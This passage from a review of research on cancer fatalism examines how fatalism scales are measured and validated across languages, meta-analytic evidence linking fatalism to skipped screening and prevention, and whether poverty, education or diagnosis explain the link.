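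Alpha also comes from a single sitting, so it can't show whether people would give the same answers later. When Esparza and colleagues retested people after one week, reliability ranged from 0.63 for internality to 0.87 for divine control, with fatalism at 0.71. At 0.71, one person's score has a typical error of about half a standard deviation, which could put someone near a cut-off on the wrong side of it.

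### Items that measure something else

None of these statistics can replace reading the items. The five-item "fatalism scale" in *Beliefs and Information Seeking in Patients With Cancer in Southwest China* had an alpha of 0.75 even though one item was a factual statement about cancer and heart disease. That alpha implies an average correlation of about 0.38 between items, and three items with the same average would have an alpha of 0.64. The extra length alone could explain why the five items had a higher alpha than the usual three.

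Including the factual item may also have affected the findings. Patients with no more than primary schooling averaged 3.74 out of 5 on the scale, and those with a degree averaged 2.69. Differences in factual knowledge could explain some of that gap, but not much, because even a two-point difference on one item would change the five-item average by only 0.4.

Cohn and Esparza del Villar's list of measures includes a stranger case. A three-item "fatalism" assessment, from a 2005 study by Hoyo and colleagues, measured how far people "perceived a lack of social support networks in case of illness". A widow with nobody to drive her to the hospital could score high on it and still have complete faith in her doctors. If she missed a test, it might be because she had no lift.

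Cohn and Esparza del Villar tried to keep unrelated measures out of their review. They excluded 24 studies that used scales based on the two best-known measures of locus of control, because those measures don't cover destiny, divine control or predetermination. But they kept Hoyo's items and two scales about people's control over events in their lives, which seem open to the same objection.

Dropping the items that fit worst doesn't reliably solve the problem. The Hispanic Community Health Study (HCHS/SOL), a large US study, used an eight-item fatalism scale by Israel Cuéllar and colleagues. The scale's alpha was only 0.58, according to HCHS/SOL's *Results of psychometric analyses, and recommendations for use of the Fatalism scale* (2015). The study's measurement group dropped the two items that agreed least with the rest, one about feeling certain of making plans work and one about feeling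 controlled by someone. Alpha rose to 0.64, still below the usual minimum.

The trimmed version kept the item "It is more important to enjoy life now than to plan for the future." Many people who think they can shape their future would still rather enjoy the present. Esparza and colleagues make a similar complaint about another study that used Cuéllar's scale, which found a correlation of 0.19 between fatalism and a score for heart and metabolic problems. They quote four of the scale's items and accept only one as a measure of fatalism: that people can't do much to change what happens in life and just have to accept things. The correlation might therefore be with living for the moment rather than with fatalism.

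Researchers disagree most openly about the HINTS statement that there are too many recommendations for preventing cancer to know which to follow. Zaidi and colleagues added it to their fatalism score, but *Rural-specific identity and associations with lifestyle behaviors and well-being among rural cancer survivors* treats it as a measure of information overload. That study found an alpha of 0.63 for this statement and two fatalism statements together, and analyzed all three separately. *The relationship between low perceived numeracy and cancer knowledge, beliefs, and affect* also classes a similar statement as overload. But it measures fatalism with "everything causes cancer" and counts the most clearly fatalistic HINTS statement, about not being able to lower your chances of getting cancer, as a test of knowledge about prevention.

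People who can't make sense of the advice may give up on prevention, which is a reason to include the recommendations statement. But overload would then be a cause of fatalism, and a researcher who combines the two in one score can't use that score to test whether one leads to the other. A separate scale for overload already exists, and *The impact of cancer information overload on negative emotions in newly diagnosed lung cancer patients* used an eight-item Chinese version with an alpha of 0.81. Someone could agree with its items, such as those about receiving more information than one wants, without thinking that cancer is unavoidable.

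The recommendations statement fits better with those items than with fatalism. Researchers could check this by giving people the statement, the overload scale and a good fatalism scale, then comparing how strongly the statement correlates with each scale. HINTS has too few questions to settle this. *Cancer Fatalism, Literacy, and Cancer Information Seeking in the American Public* recommends that future rounds of the survey include short, validated scales instead.

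### Comparing scores across languages

Researchers often use fatalism scales to compare groups, such as Spanish and English speakers. A higher average in one group means more fatalism only if the scale works the same way in both groups, a property called measurement invariance. Esparza and colleagues tested for it with 513 students who answered in English and 278 who answered in Spanish.

The test adds one requirement at a time. The researcher first checks that the same items belong together in both languages. She then checks that each item has the same loading in both, meaning that it is equally closely related to its factor, and finally that it has the same intercept. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains an intercept as the average answer expected from someone with an average level of the trait.

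One fatalism item shows why intercepts matter. The English version is that what is going to happen will happen, and the Spanish is "lo que tiene que pasar, pasará", literally "what has to happen will happen". If Spanish speakers agreed more readily because the Spanish wording sounds like a proverb, they would score higher on the item than equally fatalistic English speakers. The loading could still be the same in both languages, so only the check on intercepts would reveal the problem.

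| Required to be the same in both languages | CFI |
|---|---|
| Which items belong to which factor | 0.9782 |
| Also the loadings | 0.9784 |
| Also the intercepts | 0.9755 |
| Also the random error in each item | 0.9743 |
| Also how much the factors vary and how they correlate | 0.9736 |

By a common rule, a requirement is acceptable if CFI falls by no more than 0.01 from the starting figure. Here the total fall was less than 0.005, so the scale passed at every stage. In a chi-square test, another way to compare the models, making the loadings equal did not significantly worsen the fit, but making the intercepts equal did. Esparza and colleagues relied on CFI because chi-square is sensitive to large samples and skewed answers. That is reasonable, but the evidence for equal intercepts is still weaker than the evidence for equal loadings. CFI also measures the fit of all 30 items together,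 so one proverb-like item could behave differently without changing it much.

After the scale passed this test, the study compared the two groups and found that the English answers were more fatalistic by a fifth of a point, where scores run from 6 to 30. The test is good evidence that the translation works. However, 86% of the sample was Hispanic and everyone was a psychology student in El Paso, so the test can't show that the scale works equally well for Hispanic and non-Hispanic people, or for students and older people.

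Other comparisons rest on weaker evidence. HCHS/SOL's claim that its six-item scale is invariant across English and Spanish is based on a one-factor model with a CFI of 0.944 and an RMSEA of 0.079, only just within the looser standards. No test of equal loadings or intercepts is reported. The evidence supports using the same six items in both languages, but not comparing the average scores.

Vrinten and colleagues found in their survey that 63% of Bangladeshi women and 6% of White British women thought that cancer was predetermined. Because the survey had only one item for each belief, the team could not run an invariance test. They relied instead on careful translation, and bilingual researchers checked the meaning in every language except Somali, for which the team couldn't find anyone. A gap of 57 points is probably too large for wording to explain, but translation checks would be a poor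 basis for interpreting a gap of five points.

### Whether a total is still useful

Some researchers accept that fatalism has several parts but still defend combining them into one score. Shen and Condit (2012), in *On Measurement Instruments for Fatalism*, argue that predetermination, luck and pessimism belong to one set of beliefs. Similarly, a school science grade that combines physics and biology is informative because pupils who do well in one tend to do well in the other. Shen and Condit judge a scale by the content of its items and by how those items relate to each other and to outside variables. On these grounds they conclude that the Shen, Condit and Wright scale measures a single construct.

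The main evidence for the scale comes from a national web survey of 1,218 people, in which it had an alpha of 0.88. Its developers also found that the total score and the scores for its three parts were consistently related to belief that genes determine health, belief in the benefits of a healthier lifestyle, and the intention to live more healthily. The approach seems to work for other illnesses too, since *Psychometric Testing of a Cardiovascular Disease Fatalism Instrument* reworded a general health fatalism scale for heart disease and found an alpha of 0.89 for the 20-item version.

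The model's fit is less convincing. The three-part model had an RMSEA of 0.07, which is within the usual limit, but its CFI of 0.84 was below even the looser minimum of 0.90. The goodness-of-fit index (GFI) was 0.68, also below the usual minimum of 0.90. These cut-offs are rough, and *Construct validation of HER-WELL* (2026) points out that they transfer poorly between models with different numbers of items or different strengths of loading. Still, a CFI of 0.84 suggests that the items are related in ways that the three parts don't capture.

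The developers also tested a model with one general factor behind the three parts. It fitted exactly as well as the model without one, but this was guaranteed, so it isn't evidence for a single total. Three parts have only three correlations between them, and the general factor has three loadings with which to reproduce them, so adding it can't make the fit worse. A scale with four or more parts would have allowed a real test.

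The best remaining argument for a total score is that the parts may all relate to outside variables in the same way, in which case adding them together loses little. Shen and his colleagues found this pattern for health intentions, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Religious students in El Paso scored higher on divine control and fatalism but slightly lower on luck, so a total of all three would partly cancel out the differences.

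The British survey is a clearer warning because it used two items from the same inventory. Among women from ethnic minorities, 16% of those whose main language was English thought that cancer was predetermined, compared with 59% to 68% of those with another main language. The belief that it is too late for treatment had no clear link with language. If Vrinten and colleagues had added the two answers together, they would probably have found that women with another main language were more fatalistic about cancer. A health service might then have responded with translated leaflets about survival rates, which would not have addressed the belief that cancer is predetermined.

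## Are fatalistic people more likely to skip screening and prevention?

On average they are, but the difference is small and varies widely between studies. The best estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Cohn and Esparza del Villar, which combined 46 studies with 25,167 participants. People who skipped screening, exercise, seat belts or other recommended precautions scored an average of 0.26 standard deviations higher on fatalism than people who took them. The 95% interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, was 0.14 to 0.38. For screening alone, the average difference was 0.28, with a much wider interval of 0.01 to 0.55.

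### What a difference of 0.28 means

These figures are values of Hedges' g, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations. This lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. The formula is

g = c × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

where M₁ is the average fatalism score of people who skipped the precaution, M₂ is the average for people who took it, and SD is the standard deviation within the groups. The constant c corrects for small samples and is very close to 1 in large ones.

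In a survey by Afaya and colleagues in northern Ghana, for example, women who had not had a breast examination from a health professional in the past year averaged 6.47 on the 11-item version of Powe's inventory, compared with 6.07 for women who had. The gap is 0.40 points and the standard deviation is about 2.9, so g is about 0.14. On the same scale, a g of 0.28 would be a gap of about 0.8 points, which is less than one extra yes answer.

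If fatalism scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance that a randomly chosen non-screener is more fatalistic than a randomly chosen screener is Φ(g/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For g = 0.28, the chance is about 58%, only slightly above the 50% expected if fatalism and screening were unrelated.

The same gap corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, from the formula e^(πg/√3). The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of the less fatalistic half of a town have skipped a cancer test, an odds ratio of 1.7 means that about 42% of the more fatalistic half have skipped it. A health service would care about a gap of 12 percentage points, even though fatalism poorly predicts what any one person will do. But the interval for screening runs from practically no difference (50%,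 with an odds ratio of 1.0) to a large one (65%, with an odds ratio of 2.7).

The overall figure of 0.26 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.13, so fatalism accounts for less than 2% of the variation in behavior. Other beliefs are not much better predictors. In earlier meta-analyses that Cohn and Esparza del Villar cite, worry about breast cancer had a correlation of 0.12 with screening for it, while general self-efficacy and perceived control had correlations of 0.14 and 0.22 with healthy behavior.

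Fatalistic people are probably more likely to skip screening and prevention, but the evidence is weaker than researchers had expected. Of the 46 studies, 65% reported at least one significant link in the expected direction, but 72% reported at least one non-significant result. Of the 136 separate tests, 34% were significant in the expected direction, far more than the 2% or 3% that chance alone would produce. Looking only at the significant results would still overestimate the link. About half of the papers in the original search were theory, anecdotes or interview studies, and fewer than 7% had tested the link in the US or Canada.

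### Screening compared with everyday prevention

The meta-analysis also has separate averages for different outcomes. The last column below shows each average as the chance that a randomly chosen person who skipped the precaution is more fatalistic than one who took it. For alcohol and tobacco, the column compares users with non-users, and for knowledge, it compares less knowledgeable people with more knowledgeable people.

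| Outcome | Samples | Average g | 95% interval | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 21 | 0.28 | 0.01 to 0.55 | 58% |
| Healthy habits, such as exercise and diet | 10 | 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.23 | 54% |
| Alcohol and tobacco use | 7 | 0.11 | −0.05 to 0.27 | 53% |
| Health knowledge | 8 | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.61 | 61% |
| All behaviors (one result per sample) | 51 | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.38 | 57% |

Cohn and Esparza del Villar describe fatalism's link with screening as its strongest link with behavior. The figures don't establish that, because the interval for screening is so wide that it contains the whole interval for healthy habits. The average for healthy habits is smaller but more reliable, because the results behind it agree much more closely.

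The screening results vary widely. Gorin (2005) found a g of 1.49 for bowel cancer screening in a study of 950 people, while Magai and colleagues (2004) found −0.01 for mammograms in a study of 1,364 women. Cohn and Esparza del Villar measured the disagreement across all 21 samples with Cochran's Q and got 593. Q would be around 20 if the samples had the same true difference and varied only by chance.

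They therefore used a random-effects average, which allows the true difference to vary from study to study. When results vary this much, it gives each sample a similar weight, so one extreme result can move the average a lot. Leaving out Gorin's study would lower the average for screening to roughly 0.22, and the interval would probably include zero.

Even within one study, the link between fatalism and screening can change direction from one test to another. Among 892 women in a 2004 study of African Americans by Green and colleagues, those who had never had a breast examination were more fatalistic than those who had (a difference of 0.35), but those who had never had a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer, were *less* fatalistic (−0.44). For mammograms, the difference was −0.03.

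### Results by type of belief

Beliefs about destiny and beliefs about being helpless could have different effects, so Cohn and Esparza del Villar sorted the scales by content. Scales about helplessness, pessimism, resignation or luck had an average g of 0.34 (interval 0.19 to 0.49, ten samples). Scales about destiny, predetermination or divine control had an average of 0.24 (interval −0.06 to 0.55, six samples). Powe's inventory, which mixes both kinds of belief, had an average of 0.30.

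Cohn and Esparza del Villar reasonably conclude that the evidence doesn't support health programs that try to change beliefs about destiny or God. But the evidence also doesn't show that these beliefs are unrelated to behavior. The average for destiny is close to the average for all the studies, and with only six samples, the gap between 0.34 and 0.24 could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the questions may explain some of the largest differences. A 1996 study by Michielutte and colleagues measured fatalism with the question of why anyone should bother to check for a cancer that can't be cured. The g was 1.30 for having a skin examination by a clinician, the highest in the helplessness group, but only 0.18 for using sunscreen, which the question doesn't mention. The highest g in the destiny group, 1.12, was for prenatal genetic testing, and the scale in that case included the statement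 that there is "no point in having prenatal screening because you can't change your destiny".

A 2002 study by Facione and colleagues has a similar problem. It found a g of 0.95 between fatalism and women's stated likelihood of delaying help for a breast cancer symptom, but one of its fatalism items was about finding a lump and thinking, "well, I have to die of something." Agreeing with that item partly answers the question about delay.

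The items by Hoyo and colleagues measured a lack of social support instead of fatalism, and they also produced some of the largest differences in the review (1.04 and 0.75 for Pap tests). Removing these studies would probably lower the averages, but the studies of healthy habits mostly used more general questions and still found a small link.

### Limits of the meta-analysis

The literature search ended in July 2007, eight years before the review came out. Cohn and Esparza del Villar also excluded 60 studies with participants from outside the US and Canada, to avoid confusing cultural differences with differences in fatalism. So the average may not apply in Britain or Ghana, where health care and the chance of surviving cancer differ.

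Some of the 46 studies reported results as non-significant without giving figures. Cohn and Esparza del Villar counted these 29 results as exactly zero. For example, their table lists 13 results from Davis's 2000 study of 159 people, with 0.90 for safe sexual practices and 0.00 for each of the 12 others, including exercise, flu shots and smoke detectors. It is very unlikely that all 12 true differences were exactly zero. But leaving out the missing results would have been worse, because the 0.90 alone would then have represented the whole study.

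If a study called a result significant without giving figures, they also chose a cautious value, the smallest difference that would have been significant in a sample of that size. Both rules tend to make the average too small. Studies that found nothing may be less likely to be published, which would make the average too large, although the review reduced this problem by including dissertations.

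In a newer meta-analysis of 100 studies, fatalistic people also did less to prevent cancer. The meta-analysis is part of Chen's doctoral thesis, *Understanding cancer fatalism in communication* (2025), and is the subject of a journal article by Chen and Kim, *Cancer Fatalism in the Information Age*. The link therefore doesn't depend only on the older North American studies.

The newer meta-analysis also covers how people handle information about cancer, which matters because someone who avoids the subject may never hear about a useful test. *Media Exposure, Cancer Beliefs, and Cancer-Related Information-Seeking or Avoidance Behavior Patterns*, a study in China, found that more fatalistic people were more likely both to look for cancer information and to avoid it, though the link with avoidance was stronger.

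### Two surveys with different results

*Fatalistic Beliefs about Cancer Prevention and Three Prevention Behaviors* (Niederdeppe and Levy, 2007) is the largest study in the older meta-analysis. It used telephone interviews with 6,369 American adults from the first round of HINTS, in 2003. Only 27.0% agreed with the most clearly fatalistic statement, that people can do little to lower their risk of cancer, while 47.1% agreed that almost everything seems to cause cancer and 71.5% that there are too many recommendations to know which to follow.

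After allowing for social and demographic differences, Niederdeppe and Levy found that people with these beliefs were more likely to smoke and less likely to exercise every week or eat five or more servings of fruit and vegetables a day. The differences were small. Cohn and Esparza del Villar report a g of 0.19 for exercise, 0.13 for fruit and vegetables, and 0.02 for smoking. A g of 0.19 means that a randomly chosen person who doesn't exercise would be more fatalistic than one who does about 55% of the time. With a g of 0.02, smokers and non-smokers are almost equally fatalistic.

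A single figure for each behavior could hide a stronger link with one of the three beliefs, since answers to the statements correlated at less than 0.22. The statements are also about cancer in general, whereas Schnoll and colleagues asked people in a 2002 study about their own health, with items such as "Nothing that I do will make a difference with regard to my current health." They found a difference of g = 0.63 between smokers and former smokers, but had only 74 participants. Smokers may be no more fatalistic than others about cancer in general and still doubt that quitting would help them personally, like the man in London who thought the damage to his lungs was already done.

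In 2007, Franklin and colleagues published a survey of 1,273 randomly chosen adults in Nashville that found no link between fatalistic attitudes and the use of health care. The survey isn't among the 46 studies in the meta-analysis. A survey of that size would almost certainly have detected a difference of 0.28, so the null result is hard to attribute to chance.

But the two surveys measured different things. One Nashville item was that the respondent can handle a small health problem but "only God can control a big health issue," whereas the HINTS statements don't mention God. The outcomes also differ, because people use health care mainly when they are ill, whatever they believe, while exercise is more of a choice. Both results could be correct if doubts about prevention make people slightly less likely to exercise and faith in God doesn't stop them from seeing a doctor.

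The choice of items also affects which groups look fatalistic. In Nashville, African Americans were more likely than white respondents to agree with the fatalistic statements. In the national survey, the fatalistic beliefs were generally weaker among African Americans and Hispanics than among whites, and stronger among people with less education.

### Studies since 2022

Newer studies often find no clear link, and some find that fatalistic people get *more* screening. Pinheiro, Soroka and colleagues (2022), in *Fatalistic cancer beliefs and self-reported cancer screening behaviors among diverse urban residents*, surveyed residents of parts of Brooklyn with high cancer death rates. Theodoropoulou, Farris and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding lung cancer screening motivation*, showed eligible current and former smokers in England an invitation to a lung health check. The table compares their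 results with those from Ghana. An odds ratio below 1 means that more fatalistic people were less likely to have or want the test.

| Study | Participants | Outcome | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinheiro and colleagues | 2,341 adults aged 40 and over | Self-reported screening, high compared with low fatalism | Breast 2.01 (1.10 to 3.65); colon, women only, 1.54 (0.88 to 2.69); cervix 1.04 (0.55 to 1.99); prostate 0.53 (0.18 to 1.57) |
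| Afaya and colleagues | 1,543 women aged 25 to 75 | Self-reported breast examination in the past year, per extra point on an 11-point scale | 0.95 (0.90 to 1.01) |
| Theodoropoulou and colleagues | 1,106 adults, nearly all aged 55 to 74 | Intention to have a lung health check | 0.73 (0.41 to 1.30) |

None of the three studies used medical records. The Brooklyn result for breast screening is the only significant one in the table, and it contradicts the usual theory that fatalism reduces screening. It could be due to chance, since four tests at the usual 5% level have nearly a one-in-five chance of producing at least one false positive. But it is strong evidence that fatalism did not greatly reduce breast screening in those neighborhoods.

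The figure from Ghana is for a single point on the scale, so the difference between women several points apart would be larger. If the figure is right, a woman who answers yes to nine of the 11 items has about 26% lower odds of having had the examination than a woman who answers yes to three (0.95⁶ is 0.74). The data are also compatible with no difference. By comparison, having a health facility in the community more than doubled the odds, and so did a college or university education.

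The English estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable link in either direction. The analysis also adjusted for fear, confidence and attitudes to the test, some of which may overlap with fatalism. Intention can be a poor guide to behavior. The average intention score was 5.27 out of 6, but only 49% of the people invited in the early rollout of the actual program took up the offer.

A possible reason for the positive links is that someone who thinks of cancer as deadly has more reason to look for it. In a nationally representative sample of 613 Black adults without a history of cancer, Reese and Williamson (2025), in *Fatalism and Interest in Cancer Screening Among African American Individuals*, found more interest in screening among those who agreed that they automatically think of death when they think of cancer. With both measured on four-point scales, each additional point of agreement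 went with 0.21 points more interest. Agreement that there's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer was practically unrelated to interest (0.02). These results fit the distinction between getting cancer and dying of it.

*Beliefs associated with cancer screening behaviors*, which asked about tests people had actually had, found the opposite link for the same statement about death. Among 109 women in and around Lexington, Kentucky, 49% of those who had never had a Pap test agreed that they automatically think of death, compared with 10% of those who had. The study found no such link for mammograms or colonoscopies, but fewer than 50 people were eligible for each. The belief may make people both worry about cancer and dread the result of a test, which could increase their interest in screening without getting them to an appointment.

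The effect of a belief may also depend on where people live. In *Cancer beliefs and screening behaviors*, people in Central Harlem who agreed that there's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer were more likely to report being up to date with breast screening (odds ratio 1.45) and bowel screening (1.11). In neighboring East Harlem, people who agreed were less likely to report being up to date with either (0.77 and 0.37).

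However, the study's intervals look far too narrow. The study seems to have used its weighted total of 147,726 people as its sample size, when only 1,202 took part. Correcting this would make the intervals about 11 times wider on a logarithmic scale. For breast screening in the whole sample, the published odds ratio of 0.73 has an interval of 0.70 to 0.77, which would become roughly 0.43 to 1.24. The opposite results in the two neighborhoods could therefore be mostly noise.

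According to *The role of sex and rurality in cancer fatalistic beliefs*, most earlier studies of bowel cancer screening that allowed for other differences between people found no significant link with fatalism. *The Effects of Cancer Beliefs and Sociodemographic Factors on Colorectal Cancer Screening* compared people in Newfoundland and Labrador who had been screened with people who never had. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of six beliefs about treatment and outcomes. Among all participants aged 50 to 74, about 29% thought of cancer as a death sentence and 61% thought the treatment was worse than the disease, yet 96% believed that seeing a doctor quickly about a symptom could improve the chance of survival.

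### Reported and observed behavior

Most of these studies rely on people to say whether they had a test. People forget dates, and some claim tests they never had because they know they should have. People who want to look responsible might both exaggerate their screening and reject fatalistic statements, which would link fatalism to less reported screening even if fatalism had no effect on whether people got screened.

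In the few cases where researchers could observe what people did, the links were weak or absent. Powe's 1995 study looked at whether people completed a bowel cancer test kit, and Cohn and Esparza del Villar give it a g of 0.14, half the screening average of 0.28. The study had 192 participants, so the true difference could have been zero or well above that average. *The role of sex and rurality in cancer fatalistic beliefs* describes research by Crosby and Collins in rural Kentucky, which found that a combined fatalism score did not predict who returned a test kit. But people who believed they could do nothing to reduce their risk of bowel cancer were less likely to have had an endoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera.

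The clearest comparison of reported and observed behavior comes from seat belts. In a 1999 study, Byrd and colleagues asked 312 people whether there was any point in wearing one if you can't change your destiny. Fatalism was linked to how often people said they wore a seat belt (g = 0.32), but not significantly to whether they were wearing one when researchers observed them on one occasion. A single observation is a crude measure of a habit, so it could have missed a small difference. But people who had just rejected the idea that seat belts are pointless also had a reason to say they always wore theirs, which could have inflated the link with reported use.

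## Does fatalism cause people to skip screening, or does it reflect their circumstances?

Fatalism probably both causes some people to skip screening and reflects their circumstances, but no study has shown that fatalism by itself keeps many people from getting screened. Fatalistic people tend to be poorer and less educated, and often have more trouble getting medical care. These differences could explain a correlation as weak as the one in Cohn and Esparza del Villar's meta-analysis. Most of the studies that Powe reviewed in 2003 were descriptive or correlational, so they can't settle the question, and neither can most surveys since then.

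At least four explanations fit the correlation:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fatalism deters screening | A man throws away a test kit because he thinks cancer always kills | Changing the belief, and nothing else, raises screening |
| Circumstances produce both | A woman can't afford a test and has watched her neighbors die of cancers found late | The correlation disappears among people in similar circumstances |
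| Missing the test produces fatalism | A man who has put off his test for years decides it wouldn't have helped | Fatalism rises after missed tests among people who were equally fatalistic before |
| Fatalistic talk serves another purpose | A man who is afraid of the test tells an interviewer that it's all up to fate | People agree with fatalistic statements but otherwise talk and act as if their choices matter |

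More than one of these explanations can be true of the same person. A woman could lose faith in treatment because her neighbors couldn't afford it, and that loss of faith could then lead her to turn down a free test.

### Poverty, education and access to care

Poverty could be a confounder, something that affects both the suspected cause and the outcome and so makes them correlate. Take an imaginary town of 2,000 people, half of them with health insurance. Fatalism has no effect on screening there, so 80% of the insured and 40% of the uninsured get screened whether or not they are fatalists. But 20% of the insured are fatalists, compared with 60% of the uninsured, who have seen more people die of cancers that doctors found late.

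| | Insured | Uninsured | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatalists who get screened | 160 of 200 (80%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Others who get screened | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 800 of 1,200 (67%) |

The town's fatalists have twice the odds of missing the test that everyone else has, even though fatalism causes none of the difference. That gap is larger than the meta-analysis's average for screening, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7.

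*Fatalismo Reconsidered* (Abraído-Lanza, Viladrich and colleagues, 2007) argues that researchers have made this kind of mistake about Latinos in the United States. Health researchers had often described *fatalismo* as part of Latino culture and blamed it for low rates of cancer screening. Few studies had tested this claim while allowing for differences such as age and income. Of those that had, three linked fatalism to less screening for breast or cervical cancer, four found no effect, and one found a very weak effect on the use of bowel cancer tests. Where studies found an effect, health insurance had a much stronger one. The main reason Latinas gave for not having a test was that no doctor had recommended it.

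Abraído-Lanza and colleagues quote an earlier suggestion that fatalistic beliefs "may also reflect a rational adaptation to the obstacles to medical care". They worry that programs aimed at changing Latinos' beliefs will leave those obstacles in place. They also point out that Latinas were as likely as white women to agree that doctors could cure breast or cervical cancer if they found it early, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that their culture encourages giving up.

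Some of the evidence that Abraído-Lanza and colleagues review points to culture. Latinos who had adapted less to US culture were more fatalistic about cancer, even after researchers controlled for income and education. But a belief can come from culture without keeping people from getting screened. The strong effect of insurance doesn't prove that fatalism has no effect, either. They conclude only that the evidence is insufficient, which seems right.

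Education is another possible confounder. Keller, Toriola and Schneider (2021), in *The relationship between cancer fatalism and education*, gave Powe's inventory to 390 women in St. Louis. Those with a high school degree or less averaged 2.24, and those with a college or postgraduate degree averaged 1.83. The gap is about 0.65 standard deviations, more than twice the average gap of 0.28 between people who skip screening and people who don't. African American and white women did not differ significantly, and when the analysis included age, race and education, only education predicted the score. The racial differences that earlier researchers reported may therefore have been partly differences in schooling. However, every woman in the study had come in for a mammogram, so the study can't show why other women skip screening.

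Adjusting for circumstances is harder in practice than in the imaginary town. A survey may record whether a woman has insurance but not whether her clinic is two hours away by bus, and unrecorded differences like this can still make fatalism look like a cause of skipped screening. Adjustment can also hide part of fatalism's effect if it compares a man who has no regular doctor, because he sees no point in having one, only with other people who have no doctor.

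### Fatalism as a step between poverty and missed tests

Cost can't be the whole explanation in England, where the National Health Service offers bowel cancer screening for free. *Inequalities in cancer screening participation* reports that 35% of people in the most deprived neighborhoods took part after the first 2.6 million invitations, compared with 61% in the least deprived. To look for other explanations, Anne Miles of Birkbeck, University of London, and her team studied 529 adults aged 60 to 69 (Medical Xpress, 2011). Those with higher socioeconomic status, better self-rated health and lower cancer fatalism were more likely to do the test.

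HealthDay's *Lower Cancer Fatalism Tied to Increased Cancer Screening* reports that fatalism and self-rated health mediated the effect of socioeconomic status. Mediation means that one thing affects another by way of a third. In this case, poverty would make people more fatalistic, and fatalism would make them skip the test. Researchers usually split the total effect into two parts:

total effect = (a × b) + c′

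Here a is the effect of poverty on fatalism, b is the effect of fatalism on screening among equally poor people, and c′ is the effect of poverty on screening by every other route. The share that fatalism mediates is a × b divided by the total effect of poverty on screening, a × b + c′.

*Cancer Fatalism, Literacy, and Cancer Information Seeking in the American Public* reports this calculation for health literacy, the ability to understand and use health information. The total effect of health literacy on whether people had ever looked for cancer information was 0.21. Of that, 0.03 (14%) was mediated by the belief that there's not much you can do to lower your chances of getting cancer. Believing that everything causes cancer and associating cancer with death mediated none of the effect.

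The 14% figure takes 0.21 as the total effect, which is not adjusted for other differences such as age and income, although the direct effect of 0.09 is. If the total is instead the sum of the direct and indirect effects, 0.12, the same belief mediates about 25% of it.

A bigger problem is that respondents reported whether they had *ever* looked for cancer information, but reported only their current beliefs. Some had probably looked years earlier and learned that not smoking lowers their risk, in which case looking for information reduced their fatalism. A cross-sectional survey, which measures everything at one time, can't distinguish this from the researchers' explanation.

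Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a survey finds correlations of 0.30 between poverty and fatalism, 0.20 between poverty and missed screening, and 0.15 between fatalism and missed screening. If the researcher assumes that fatalism causes missed screening, then b is

(0.15 − 0.30 × 0.20) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.10

and fatalism mediates about 15% of the effect of poverty on missed screening. If she assumes that missed screening causes fatalism, a similar calculation shows missed screening mediating about 6% of the effect of poverty on fatalism. Both models reproduce all three correlations exactly, so she has to choose between them on other grounds.

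Published studies differ on whether fatalism causes people to avoid cancer information or results from avoiding it. *Examining the Role of Information Behavior in Linking Cancer Risk Perception* used a cross-sectional survey of 2,358 internet users in China and treated avoidance as a cause of fatalism. It concluded that looking for health information online reduces fatalism. Other researchers treat fatalism as the cause. Either could be right, and fatalism and avoidance could also reinforce each other.

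Miles and her colleagues followed a cohort over time and measured beliefs before people received a test kit, which rules out the possibility that ignoring the kit produced the beliefs. It doesn't rule out confounders, and English studies suggest several. For *Social cognitive mediators of sociodemographic differences in colorectal cancer screening uptake*, Lo, Waller and colleagues interviewed 1,309 people aged 60 to 70 and found sizable coefficients for perceived barriers (−0.40) and social norms (0.33). In *South Asian Ethnicity, Socio-economic Status and Psychological Mediators of FOBt Colorectal Screening*, low self-efficacy and the perceived drawbacks of doing the test fully accounted for the effect of socioeconomic status. A person who finds the test disgusting, knows nobody who has done it and doubts that he could do it properly may also say that cancer is a death sentence. An analysis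 that includes only his fatalism would attribute the effects of the other factors to fatalism.

### Fatalism that comes afterward

Cancer itself can make people fatalistic. In *The association between fatalistic beliefs and late stage at diagnosis*, Lyratzopoulos, Liu and colleagues studied 4,319 Americans with lung or bowel cancer. They measured fatalism with four statements about life in general, such as "People die when it is their time to die and nothing can change that", and added the answers into a score from 4 to 16. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that 25.4% of patients with the highest score had stage IV cancer, the most advanced stage, compared with 16.5% of those with the lowest.

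Fatalistic people may wait longer before they see a doctor about symptoms, but the diagnosis could also have caused the fatalism. The interviews took place four to six months after diagnosis, when patients with stage IV cancer had good reason to think their time had come. Lyratzopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they also mention unpublished data from Powe in which cancer fatalism fell after diagnosis.

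Another of their results fits the reverse explanation slightly better. When they grouped stages III and IV and compared them with stages I and II, the odds ratio for each point of fatalism fell from 1.05 to 1.03, and the interval reached 1.00. Delay should move patients from early to late stages generally, whereas a terminal prognosis mainly affects people at stage IV. But the difference between the two odds ratios is too small to show which explanation is right. The study also left out patients who had died or were too ill for an interview, and those patients more often had advanced cancer.

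The same question arises with other illnesses. Nageeb and colleagues note that fatalistic people have more chronic conditions, such as high blood pressure and diabetes, and that some scholars wonder whether fatalism is a response to being ill. A man who has followed his doctor's advice for ten years and still has high blood pressure might reasonably conclude that following the advice does little for him.

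Evidence that missing screening makes people more fatalistic is weaker. *Cancer Fatalism Among African American Women* (Thompson, McQueen and Kreuter, 2016) followed 489 women for six months. Whether a woman had ever had a mammogram before the study helped predict her fatalism at six months, even after adjusting for her fatalism at the start. This suggests that past screening may affect later belief. But mammogram history had no significant link with fatalism at the start and did not predict it at three months, so the six-month result could be due to chance.

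To test this properly, researchers would need to measure fatalism in people who have never been invited to screening, invite them, and measure it again in those who went and those who didn't. If the people who stayed away were no more fatalistic than the others at first but became so later, they probably adopted the belief to explain not going.

### What people use fatalistic talk for

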